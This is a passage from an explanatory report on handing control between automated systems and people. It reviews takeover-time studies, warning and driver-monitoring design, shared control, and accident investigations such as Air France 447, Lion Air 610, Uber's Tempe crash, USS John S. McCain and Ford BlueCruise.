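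The effect of practice suggests that the averages are too optimistic. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people drove under several conditions, so many of the measured takeovers were not their first. A driver who has to take over only twice a year will be closer to a beginner each time. Some studies also left out participants who never responded, which makes the group's average look faster than it was.

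An earlier experiment showed that takeover times vary widely among drivers when nobody rushes them. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to read a newspaper or monitor the car, and to take over when prompted. They drove a simulator at 70 mph and received a request every 30 to 45 seconds, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017). Takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers who were reading were slower and varied more.

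The university advised designers to look at the range of times as well as the average. The meta-analysis supports this advice, because conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread (correlation 0.82). But designers can't tell from an average how often a driver is asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results are unsuitable for estimating crash likelihood or setting a generally safe time budget.

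### How long control stays poor

A driver who has taken back control may still drive poorly. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied drivers in a simulator as they resumed control from a highly automated car. In one condition the automation switched off at regular intervals, and in the other it switched off after the driver had looked away from the road for a certain time.

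Drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane, whether or not the switch came at regular intervals. The car was travelling at 70 mph, according to the *Literature Review of Handover Issues* from Venturer, a British driverless-car project, so it covered more than a kilometre in that time. After a lag of about 10 seconds, steering was steadier when the switch came at regular intervals. Being ready for the hand-over therefore improved steering but did not noticeably shorten the recovery.

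In the earlier example, the car took 27 seconds to pass through 600 metres of roadworks at 80 km/h. If recovery takes as long at that speed, the driver will leave the roadworks before their steering has settled. A designer would then have to use the higher error rate for the whole stretch instead of the 3% rate for a prepared driver.

Drivers can respond quickly but badly when they take control back. Venturer describes a 2009 experiment by Merat and Jamson in which drivers responded at once to the hand-over signal but braked less effectively than people who had been driving all along. The review attributes this to reduced situation awareness. Zhang and colleagues also cite studies in which drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered too hard. Rewarding designs for the shortest takeover time could therefore favour those that startle people.

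Researchers have no standard measure of a good takeover. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in the literature, including steering corrections, heart rate and reported workload. One common choice is the minimum time to collision. At each moment, researchers calculate how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed its motion, and record the lowest value. A longer minimum suggests a safer takeover, but a driver may achieve it by braking abruptly enough to alarm the passengers or the driver behind.

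The way a takeover is measured should depend on whether the question is about performance or consequences. Steadiness in the lane is evidence about performance, while minimum time to collision is closer to a measure of consequences. A driver can weave slightly for 40 seconds on an empty road without coming near a crash, or steer smoothly into a closed lane.

### A time budget at 30 metres per second

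At 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h, a 10-second warning uses 300 metres of road. The machine must therefore recognise its own limit at least 300 metres ahead. The law's minimum warning times are covered in *What guidelines exist for safe switching, and what supports them?*

Liang and colleagues suggest adjusting the warning to the driver and the situation:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

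The buffer leaves time for the manoeuvre, such as changing lanes, and for errors in the prediction. Across ten studies that had recommended a time budget, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds. A vehicle moving at 30 metres per second travels about 260 metres in that combined time.

That average is weak evidence of which buffer is best. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended buffer was the longest tested, the only one tested, or longer than any tested, so the average partly reflects what the researchers chose to test. In an experiment cited by Liang and colleagues that directly compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below a preset rate.

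A time budget that suits the average driver is also too short for many others. The figures below assume that half of all drivers take over within 4.5 seconds and that the rest form a long tail of slower responses. They use a log-normal distribution, a common shape for response times, with an invented spread of 0.6 on the logarithmic scale.

| Drivers who have not taken over in time | Warning needed | Distance at 30 m/s |
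|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4.5 s | 135 m |
| 1 in 10 | 9.7 s | 291 m |
| 1 in 100 | 18.2 s | 545 m |
| 1 in 1,000 | 28.7 s | 862 m |

A 10-second warning is more than twice as long as the median driver needs, but about one driver in 11 still fails to take control in time. These distances include no buffer, but the calculation also ignores that people hurry when they have less time. Real drivers might therefore respond faster under pressure than their unhurried times suggest, though they would brake and steer more harshly.

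Slowing down can give the driver more time to take over. Suppose the machine detects the roadworks only 150 metres ahead. At a constant 30 metres per second, the driver has 5 seconds. If the car brakes steadily at 2 m/s², they have 6.3 seconds and reach the roadworks at 62 km/h. At 3 m/s², they have 10 seconds, but by then the car has stopped in a motorway lane.

The machine can't detect every limit in advance. If a sensor fails without notice and the machine can no longer drive, setting a longer warning time doesn't help. For limits the machine can detect in advance, Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors or communication between vehicles, instead of trying to make people respond faster.

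A warning can also come too early, because drivers who see no reason for it may treat it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes improve as the warning gets longer, reach a peak, and then slowly get worse, but they have not yet fitted this curve to data. Studies disagree about where the peak might be. One tested warnings from 3 to 60 seconds and found 10 seconds an acceptable balance between safety and efficiency. In another, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure, since a warning can give drivers enough time to avoid a crash and still feel rushed.

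### Why monitoring makes takeover harder

People are poor at watching for rare events over long periods, which is what drivers must do if they are to monitor the road while the machine drives and be ready to take control at any moment. In 1948, Norman Mackworth published experiments modelled on the work of wartime radar operators, who waited for rare signals on a screen. Participants missed more signals the longer they watched, despite their instructions and motivation to do well. Cabrall, Eriksson and de Winter (2018), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, note that researchers have since published thousands of reports on this loss of vigilance.

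A complacent person checks the machine less because it seems not to need checking, whereas a person losing vigilance tries to watch and fails. Cabrall and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Victoria Banks and others analysed video of people driving a Tesla on real roads with Autopilot on. The drivers showed signs of trusting the system too much and did not monitor it properly. Banks and her co-authors suggested that the driver should either drive or have no driving role at all.

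Complacency can be reasonable on any given trip, as in the earlier example of a car that fails once in 50,000 trips. Telling drivers to pay attention doesn't change what they learn from thousands of uneventful trips.

Drivers can also lose situation awareness without falling asleep or trusting the car too much. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists three causes: poor monitoring, poor feedback from the machine, and lower engagement when the machine does more of the work. Better displays improve the feedback, but they help only once the driver looks at them. Automation also frees people to do other things, so a driver may be watching a film partly because the car has taken over the driving.

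Skills may fade over months or years. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with the hardest cases while taking away the practice they need to handle them. Some skills seem to last better than others. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying was rusty but largely intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the usual displays and recognising instrument failures.

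Steering practice alone may therefore not be enough for a driver. A person who can still hold a lane perfectly may have lost the habit of checking which lanes are closing, and a short steering test would not reveal this.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

These problems suggest that automation involves a trade-off between routine performance and handling failures. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey tested this in 2014 by combining 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved, but people performed worse when the automation failed and tended to have lower situation awareness. The National Academies and others call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

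The harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. The motorway car would pose less of this risk if it highlighted the cones on a display than if it chose when to change lanes, because the driver would still have to decide what to do and so would stay closer to the task.

Despite this trade-off, more automation can do less harm on average if failures are rare enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a basic system does 0.3 units of harm on a normal trip and 5 when it fails, while a more automated system does 0.1 and 100. If each fails on one trip in 1,000, the basic system averages about 0.30 units of harm per trip and the more automated one about 0.20. The basic system does less harm on average only if both fail more often than about once in 480 trips. A limit on catastrophic harm could still rule out the more automated system, even if its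 average harm is lower.

Jamieson and Skraaning dispute that the trade-off carries over to complex workplaces, and reported in 2020 that they had not found it in studies of realistic process control. Experienced control room operators work as a team and have procedures to fall back on, which may give them protection that laboratory participants lack. A driver alone has less of this protection, so the laboratory results may be more relevant to driving than to running a power plant.

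Some critics say the scales of automation that such studies rely on treat people and machines as interchangeable. David Kaber and Mica Endsley reply that designers need a way to specify who does what, and that the scales help predict effects on awareness and workload. The National Academies committee found that intermediate automation improves awareness compared with full automation, but generally not enough to overcome the problems of being out of the loop.

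The most dangerous level of automation may also be in the middle of the scale. Lu and colleagues cite researchers who describe an "uncanny valley" of driving automation, where the machine does nearly everything but still depends on a person to watch it. This is compatible with the lumberjack effect, because failures get harder for the person to handle as automation increases, until the machine can handle them itself.

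### Warnings and driver monitoring

Several car makers use warnings that escalate if the driver doesn't respond. Cabrall and colleagues reconstructed Tesla's warning sequence from owners' videos from 2016 and 2017, so the reported times are approximate and the system may have changed since. The sequence starts with a message to hold the steering wheel.

| Time after the first message | What the car does | Distance covered at 30 m/s |
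|---|---|---|
| 2 s | Border of the display pulses | 60 m |
| 15 s | One pair of beeps | 450 m |
| 25 s | Two pairs of beeps | 750 m |
| 30 s | Continuous beeps and a red message, and the car begins to slow | 900 m |
| 37 s | Hazard lights come on | Less than 1,110 m, because the car is slowing |

This sequence responds to a driver who seems inattentive, so it can start long before a takeover is needed. It would be far too slow if the driver had to take over for roadworks 300 metres ahead. The videos show what the car does but not whether drivers become more attentive.

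The evidence is stronger for the type of signal. In the meta-analysis, people took over about 1.4 seconds sooner with sound or vibration than with a visual signal alone. Combining signals reduces the time by less. In one experiment summarised by Liang and colleagues, people watching a video took over after 2.23 seconds with sound, 2.05 with sound and vibration, and 1.95 with sound, vibration and a visual signal. A designer who already uses sound may therefore gain more by keeping phones out of drivers' hands, and Zhang and colleagues recommend mounted displays for that reason.

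Driver monitoring could help the car predict how long a takeover will take. Sensors in the wheel and pedals detect whether the driver is in position, while cameras track where the driver is looking. Liang and colleagues call both types of signal ready for use, but in their comparison they rate the evidence on gaze as still emerging. Low light or an obstructed view can interfere with the cameras. Heart-rate sensors may reveal something about the driver's mental state, but movement and other noise disturb the signal.

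The car's response to this information also matters. In the experiment by Merat and colleagues, the automation switched off when the driver had looked away for too long, and the driver's gaze and steering were then less stable than after a regular switch. Switching off the automation because the driver is inattentive gives control to someone who has just shown that they are not ready. While the car can still drive, it makes more sense for it to warn the driver earlier, slow down or refuse to continue on a difficult road.

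### Practice through periodic manual control

Giving people regular turns at the task addresses complacency and skill decay more directly than a warning does. In the flight-simulator experiment described earlier, people monitored the automation better after 10 minutes of manual work. The National Academies cite other studies in which alternating between manual and automatic control reduced workload, kept operators more engaged or preserved their skills.

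The studies cover different tasks, and few involve cars, so they don't establish how often a driver should practise. Each turn at the wheel also adds two hand-overs. If steering stays unsettled for 35 to 40 seconds, about a third of a two-minute turn falls in the period that practice is supposed to make safer. Longer turns on quiet roads would avoid much of this risk, but they would give little practice in the situations where the machine needs help.

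Drivers could practise those situations in a simulator. Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing and training drivers instead of designing ever more elaborate requests. The one-second improvement from a first takeover to a second supports this, but both takeovers happened in the same experiment, so it doesn't show whether the benefit lasts until a real request six months later.

### Sharing control during the takeover

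With the gradual hand-over in the previous section, drivers steered more steadily but left smaller gaps to obstacles. *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2021) tested a simpler form of sharing with 32 drivers, aged 22 to 34, in a desktop simulator. When the automation gave up sole control, the driver either took full control or shared it equally with software that imitated an experienced driver.

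Participants followed another car along a city street and were told to monitor their surroundings. In the ordinary scenario, the automation failed and the car in front braked hard one second later. In the urgent scenario, the request to take over and the braking came at the same time. Sharing control significantly increased the minimum time to collision in both scenarios. It did not significantly reduce two other measures of risk, which record how long the time to collision stays below a threshold and how far below it falls.

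Drivers generally braked later when they shared control, perhaps because they relied on the software. In the urgent scenario, minimum time to collision rose by more than 0.2 seconds for 26 of the 32 drivers, changed little for five and fell for one. Several drivers crashed while sharing control. A fixed equal split of control may contribute to such crashes, because a driver who brakes fully while the software does not brake gets only half the braking they ask for.

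Zhou and colleagues link poor results in the urgent scenario to a higher mental workload, but the group that did worse had only one person, too few to support the link. Their finding that sharing suits women better is also weakly supported. All ten women were in the group that improved, but so were 16 of the 22 men.

A larger problem is that the ordinary scenario represents a failure such as a broken sensor, yet the software keeps steering and braking like an expert. In a real car, the fault that triggers the takeover may also stop the software from helping. Sharing control is more plausible when the machine can still drive but is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, as at a motorway exit. The experiment also gives little evidence about drivers who were watching a film, because its participants had been watching the road.

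### Asking for help before control has to pass

*Autonomy Degradation Workspace* (Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg) proposes that the machine prompt a person for a decision earlier and keep control in the meantime, whereas the other remedies prepare the person to take control. Its example is a future air traffic control system in which software keeps aircraft apart while a human controller sets plans and goals.

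Two aircraft are on course to pass within five nautical miles of each other, which is closer than the rules allow. The software's best solution is to turn one of them slightly to the right, but this would bring it too close to the border of a neighbouring sector, which another controller manages. The software isn't authorised to arrange an exception. It could turn the aircraft left, which would make the flight longer, but it consults the human first.

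The process has four steps. The software identifies that it needs help, and then judges whether, when and how to ask. The controller considers the question and responds, and the software carries out the solution. The software monitors how busy the controller is to choose when to ask, but it has to ask before it is too late for the turn to work. It always presents information at the level the controller works at, so it asks about a trade-off between two routes instead of listing headings and speeds.

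The controller doesn't have to reconstruct the whole traffic situation or start directing aircraft by hand, which avoids much of the performance loss from switching. A late answer is also less dangerous because the software can still make the left turn. The concept resembles Friday's strategies for meetings, with more attention to how the question fits the person's work.

Nylin and colleagues developed the idea with one scripted traffic scenario, because software this autonomous does not yet exist in air traffic control. The scenario shows how the steps could fit together in time, but not whether controllers would answer faster or make better decisions. Frequent questions could also burden controllers.

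A car could use the same approach two kilometres before roadworks, by asking the driver whether to leave at the next exit or prepare to take over. At 30 metres per second, the driver would have over a minute to decide, and the car could take the exit by default if it can drive that route. There would be no time to ask if a sensor failed without warning.

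## How have hand-overs failed in real accidents?

Experiments can measure how long a takeover takes, but they rarely begin with a fault that neither the person nor the machine can identify. Accident investigators often have to explain such cases. They use flight recorders, car data and ships' logs to work out who or what had control at each moment, and what information the person and the machine had. The investigations covered here concern two airliners, a self-driving test car, a warship and two crashes involving the same model of Ford.

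### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying overnight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The computers received conflicting speed readings, and the autopilot disconnected.

The official account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau. Times are in Universal Time.

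| Time | Who had control | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot, then right-seat co-pilot | The autopilot disconnects with an alarm. The co-pilot says he has the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 2:10:16 | Right-seat co-pilot | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speed readings |
| 2:10:51 | Right-seat co-pilot | A stall warning starts and continues for 54 seconds. He keeps pulling up |
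| About 2:11:37 | Left-seat co-pilot, for a moment | The right-seat co-pilot takes control back without saying so |
| About 2:11:45 | Right-seat co-pilot | The captain has just returned. The stall warning stops |
| 2:14:28 | Right-seat co-pilot | The aircraft hits the Atlantic, killing everyone on board |

Control passed smoothly at first. The alarm alerted the crew that the autopilot was off, and one co-pilot immediately said he had control. But they had no notice beforehand, and the aircraft now behaved differently. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) reports that it had also switched to "alternate law", a mode in which the computers no longer prevent a stall. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, so pulling the nose up makes a stall worse.

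AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* points out that the pilots never mentioned the stall warning. The design of the warning also made the stall harder to recognise. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the sensor readings as invalid and silenced the warning. If the co-pilot eased the nose down, which was the right thing to do, the measured speed could rise enough to bring the warning back.

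The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew still didn't recognise the stall. The hand-over failed during stabilisation because the crew had control for more than four minutes without understanding what the aircraft was doing.

### Lion Air 610

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The machine repeatedly took control of the trim back from the pilots, rather than handing control to them. The trim sets the angle of the horizontal tail, which pushes the nose up or down.

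A system called MCAS automatically trimmed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS took its data from only one sensor, which was faulty, according to the summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, the Indonesian safety committee. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

The sensor on the captain's side read about 21 degrees too high. Once the crew had retracted the flaps, the wing panels that add lift for take-off, MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain used a switch on the control column to trim it back up. This stopped MCAS, but five seconds after he released the switch, it pushed the nose down again because the sensor reading was still too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times.

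Each override therefore gave the captain control of the trim for only a few seconds. A longer dwell time, the minimum time between switches covered in *Can switching between two sound controllers make the system unstable?*, would only have slowed the cycle, because the sensor would still have been wrong at each switch.

Shortly before the crash, the captain handed the controls to the first officer. The first officer made shorter nose-up corrections, and the nose-down trim built up until the crew could no longer hold the aircraft level.

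Two cockpit switches could have cut power to the trim motor, and pilots had a procedure for using them if the trim started running by itself. But a runaway trim normally keeps going, and this one stopped whenever the captain pressed his trim switch. Several other alarms were also active. MCAS was acting on a single false reading, and the crew knew that the nose kept dropping but not why.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

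On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software and the employee were doing.

| Time before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Driving at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
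| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Judges a collision imminent, but delays any braking for a second | Looking down |
| About 1 s | Still delaying | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Loses control to the operator | Starts to steer left |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The software had tracked her for about 100 metres, classifying her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. Whenever the classification changed, the software predicted her path without using her earlier movements, so it didn't recognise that she was crossing.

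Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms. They had also ruled out emergency braking when it could only make a crash less severe. In those cases, the design relied on the operator to take over. She had 1.2 seconds after the software judged a collision imminent, less than half the average takeover time in the studies collected by Zhang and colleagues. She looked up before the alert, so she was probably reacting to what she saw.

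### USS John S. McCain

The destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait on 21 August 2017, killing ten sailors and injuring 48, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019). The hand-over was between people at different control stations, not between a person and an autonomous machine, but the steering passed through a computerised control system and the crew lost track of which station controlled it.

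| Time | Station with steering | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5:19 | Helm | The commander sees that the helmsman is struggling to steer and set the speed, and orders a second sailor, the lee helmsman, to take the throttles |
| 5:20:39 | Lee helm | The crew transfer steering there by accident. The helmsman's controls stop working, and the crew believe they have lost steering |
| About 5:23 | Aft steering, a backup station | A sailor takes over at a station already set to 33 degrees of left rudder |
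| 5:24 | Several further transfers have taken place | The ships collide |

The steering equipment worked throughout. According to Naval Safety Command's *This Day in Naval Safety History*, the helmsman had been holding 1 to 4 degrees of right rudder to compensate for the current. When steering moved to the lee helm, the rudder returned to the centre and the ship began to turn left.

The crew had also accidentally unlinked the two engines' throttles, so when they tried to slow down, only the left engine responded at first, which pulled the ship further left. The Maritime Executive describes how aft steering then took over and the rudder swung from the centre to hard left. Each sailor acted on a reasonable belief about one part of the ship, but none of them knew who controlled each part.

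### Ford's hands-free driving system

Ford's BlueCruise steers a car and controls its speed on mapped motorways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to override it without a prompt from the car.

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) investigates two night-time crashes from early 2024. In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at 75 mph hit a stationary Honda and killed its driver. In Philadelphia, a Ford travelling at 72 mph hit a stopped car, which struck another, and two people died. In both crashes, the investigators found no sign that the Ford or its driver braked or steered to avoid the collision.

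Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control doesn't slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking suddenly for a sign or bridge could endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual didn't specifically mention the 65 mph limit. Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars, but Ford told investigators it would not expect such systems to respond reliably to a stationary car at that speed at night. The designers accepted more missed vehicles to get fewer false alarms, and relied on the driver to deal with the misses.

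The cars monitored whether their drivers were looking at the road. In San Antonio, the system alerted the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. It also recorded what he did in the last five seconds.

| Time before impact | Where the driver looked | Effect on the alert timer |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0–3.6 s | Navigation screen | Counts 1.4 s |
| 3.6–3.2 s | Road | Resets |
| 3.2–1.6 s | Navigation screen | Counts 1.6 s |
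| 1.6–1.2 s | Road | Resets |
| 1.2–0.2 s | Navigation screen | Counts 1.0 s |
| 0.2–0 s | Road | Resets |

The system alerts drivers when they look away for five seconds without a break, but a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds resets the timer. The system therefore rated the driver as attentive up to the crash. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The Honda had been in his line of sight for about 12 seconds.

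In Philadelphia, the driver faced forward for the last five seconds before the crash. A camera image shows her holding what looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had another person hold a phone there in the same model of car, the system classified looking at the phone as looking at the road. The driver's estimated blood alcohol level was about twice the state's legal limit, and she was going 27 mph over the speed limit in a work zone.

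### Five kinds of failure

These accidents suggest five ways a hand-over can fail, although a single accident may involve several. The last column shows how strongly the investigation supports the claim that the change would have altered the outcome.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Main example | Change that might have helped | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | The request leaves too little time | Tempe | Brake earlier, and keep the car's original emergency braking on | Strong |
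| Unannounced | Control passes without notice | Air France 447 | Replace the probes, and train crews to fly by hand at high altitude | Strong for the probes, moderate for training |
| Contested | Human and machine keep undoing each other's actions | Lion Air 610 | Compare two sensors, and let the pilot's override last | Strong |
| Misunderstood | People are wrong about who has control | USS John S. McCain | Require both stations to confirm a transfer | Moderate |
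| Unanswered | The person doesn't respond adequately | San Antonio | Add up short glances away from the road | Weak to moderate |

The alert in Tempe came late. An earlier one might have helped, but earlier automatic braking would not have depended on the operator. Uber's modified Volvo came with collision warning and emergency braking, which Uber switched off when its own software was driving. The NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations are good evidence, though Volvo was assessing its own product.

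Uber told investigators that its revised software would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). The car was then about 70 metres away, and braking at 4 m/s² would have stopped it in less than 50 metres. But Uber's engineers already knew which situation the software had to handle, so this result is weak evidence of how it would have handled a different one.

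The Air France autopilot could hardly have warned the crew in advance, because the speed readings failed suddenly. Better speed probes could have made the hand-over unnecessary. According to AVweb, Airbus and Air France knew about the problem and had begun modifying aircraft two days before the crash. Europe's aviation regulator had studied earlier icing incidents but decided not to make the modification mandatory.

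Because new probes would not help a crew with a different sensor fault, the French investigators also recommended training in manual flying at high altitude. Neither co-pilot had received this training. It would have addressed a clear weakness, but nobody can know whether they would have recovered with it.

Designers could also make the hand-over less abrupt. For example, when the speed readings fail, the aircraft could briefly hold its pitch and engine power steady while the crew work out what is wrong. The accident gives this idea some indirect support, because the aircraft was in steady flight until the co-pilot pulled the nose up. But holding pitch and power steady would be dangerous if the aircraft was already climbing steeply or descending.

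Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree and acts only once in response to a false reading, and so that the pilot can always overcome it with the control column. The two sensors on the Lion Air aircraft disagreed by about 21 degrees, so the first change would have kept MCAS off. The accident data strongly support that change, but Boeing's assurance that the new software will prevent the same conditions from ever recurring is a manufacturer's promise and is contested.

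Relying on a procedure is a weaker safeguard. After the crash, Boeing and the US regulator reminded pilots of the cut-off switches, which disconnect power to the trim motor. Less than five months later, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on another 737 MAX, in Ethiopia. The crew used the switches, but at high speed they couldn't move the trim wheel by hand. They appear to have restored power to the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. An override has to leave the person able to control the machine.

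On the USS John S. McCain, the steering was in "backup manual mode", which allowed one station to take control without the other's agreement. In its summary of the findings, the NTSB lists this as a contributing factor. Requiring both stations to confirm a transfer would probably have prevented the accidental transfer. But a warship needs a station that can take over if the bridge is destroyed, so the rule would need an exception for emergencies. After an emergency takeover, every station could clearly show which one has control.

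A bumpless transfer would also have helped. If each new station had started from the current rudder angle, the rudder would not have returned to the centre at 5:20 or swung hard left at 5:23. This follows from the sequence of events, but the NTSB put more weight on the Navy's training, procedures and oversight. Even with a smooth transfer, the helmsman would not have known why his controls didn't work.

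**Unanswered.** Neither Ford prompted its driver to take over, so the crashes were also unannounced failures. The San Antonio driver did not respond adequately to the prompt to watch the road. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, expects a system to detect when a driver looks away for a total of 10 seconds within 30 seconds. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB estimated that the San Antonio driver exceeded this limit.

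But he had already received two alerts in those 30 seconds and looked at the screen again after the second, so a third might not have worked either. A stronger response would be to slow the car whenever the driver keeps looking away, even if each glance is short. BlueCruise slows the car only if the driver doesn't look back at the road after a series of alerts.

The case for limiting speed in Philadelphia is stronger because the benefit doesn't depend only on the driver's response. If the Ford had been traveling at 45 mph instead of about 71, the stopped car would have been visible for 7.9 seconds instead of 5, and the Ford would have had about 40% of the kinetic energy. The NTSB found that at 45 mph, the warning and braking systems would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash. It recommended that Ford tie the cruising speed more closely to the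 speed limit and prevent drivers from turning off emergency braking while using BlueCruise.

A stalled driverless taxi's request for remote help can also go unanswered. *What happens when one person is on call for many machines?* covers these cases.

### What accident reports leave out

Successful hand-overs rarely lead to an accident report. Investigations can therefore show how hand-overs fail, but not how often they fail or what people do differently when one succeeds.

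The same Lion Air aircraft had a similar fault on its previous flight. That crew switched off the trim motor, adjusted the trim by hand and landed safely. They had an extra pilot in the cockpit, which may have helped. The defect log entry was incomplete, and mechanics did not fix the fault. The successful takeover could have been a warning, but investigators paid attention to it mainly because the next crew died. Before Air France 447, other Airbus crews had also lost their speed readings to ice and kept control.

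Leaving out successful hand-overs can make a common behaviour look like a cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that the driver was looking away in 8 of 10 crashes. If drivers using the system look away 80% of the time, the crashes provide no evidence that looking away is dangerous. If they look away 20% of the time, the risk per minute is 16 times higher when they do. An investigator who sees only the crashes can't tell which is true.

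Accident reports point to distraction as a cause of failed hand-overs, and controlled experiments also show that using a handheld device delays takeovers. But accident reports are poor evidence of how large the effect is. The NTSB cites a study in which drivers on real roads received a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average while using a system that required their hands on the wheel. The warnings before a crash may therefore look alarming even if drivers get the same sequence many times without crashing.

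The record of failures is incomplete. Ford reported 35 incidents involving its partial automation to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and December 2025. It learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks afterwards from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month afterwards from the NTSB. Crashes that nobody posts about or investigates are more likely to go unreported, so the regulator's database probably undercounts minor ones.

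The NTSB recommended better crash recorders and a system that notifies the manufacturer of relevant crashes. These would record failures more fully but still leave out most successful takeovers. One of Ford's data programmes already records changes in drivers' attention in a limited number of randomly selected cars, whether or not they crash. Ford could use these data to study how drivers respond to alerts on ordinary trips.

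### Who gets the blame?

In Tempe, the operator was the last person who could have prevented the crash, and she was watching a television show on her phone. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for the failure of a system they only partly controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

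The operator had 0.2 seconds after the alert, which was too little time to react. But she had 5.6 seconds after the first detection, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. However, the vigilance research in *How quickly and how well can a person take control back?* suggests that lapses in attention are likely over a whole shift.

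Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked whether the remaining one was following the rules. The operator in this crash still chose to stream a television show. But the company could have predicted that some operators would stop watching the road, and it had switched off equipment that might have protected the pedestrian when this one did.

One way to judge whether blame is fair is to ask what another competent person would have done with the same time, information and controls. The San Antonio crash comes close to offering that comparison, because a driver ahead of the Ford saw the same Honda and changed lanes. This suggests that an attentive person could have avoided the Honda, although that driver was driving manually and so already had control of her car. The previous crew's success on the Lion Air aircraft shows that recovery was possible, but not that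 most crews would have diagnosed a system they had never heard of.

The French investigators listed "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path" among the causes. That is accurate, but an airline that considered only this cause could blame the co-pilot and change nothing. The investigators also identified the missing training and a stall warning that could stop while the aircraft was still stalled, and other pilots could face both problems.

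The label "probable cause" can also mislead. In both Ford crashes, the NTSB gave the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause and listed problems with the car as contributing factors. For the McCain, it gave the Navy's lack of effective oversight as the probable cause and listed the crew's mistakes as contributing. These labels don't measure each party's share of the blame or show which change would prevent the most future accidents. Singapore's investigators wrote in their own report on the McCain that readers should not take the findings as apportioning blame, according to Professional Mariner's *Report cites 'sudden turn' by USS John S. McCain before fatal collision*.

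The poor design of Ford's BlueCruise does not excuse the Philadelphia driver's decision to drive after drinking. The system allowed her to drive at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone and would not have detected that she was looking at a phone. She faces a charge of homicide while driving under the influence, and the case had no trial date when Newsday covered the NTSB's findings.

Design can influence how many drivers misuse a system. The NTSB cites a survey in which the share of owners who were comfortable treating their partially automated car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across three manufacturers. A gap that large is hard to explain by individual carelessness alone, though different brands may attract different drivers.

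## What happens when one person is on call for many machines?

The driver in the roadworks example has only one car to take over. A company that runs driverless taxis can't put a person in each one, so it keeps a small team in an operations centre, and each member helps whichever car needs it next. How long a car waits for help then depends on how many others are waiting.

### Advising and driving from a distance

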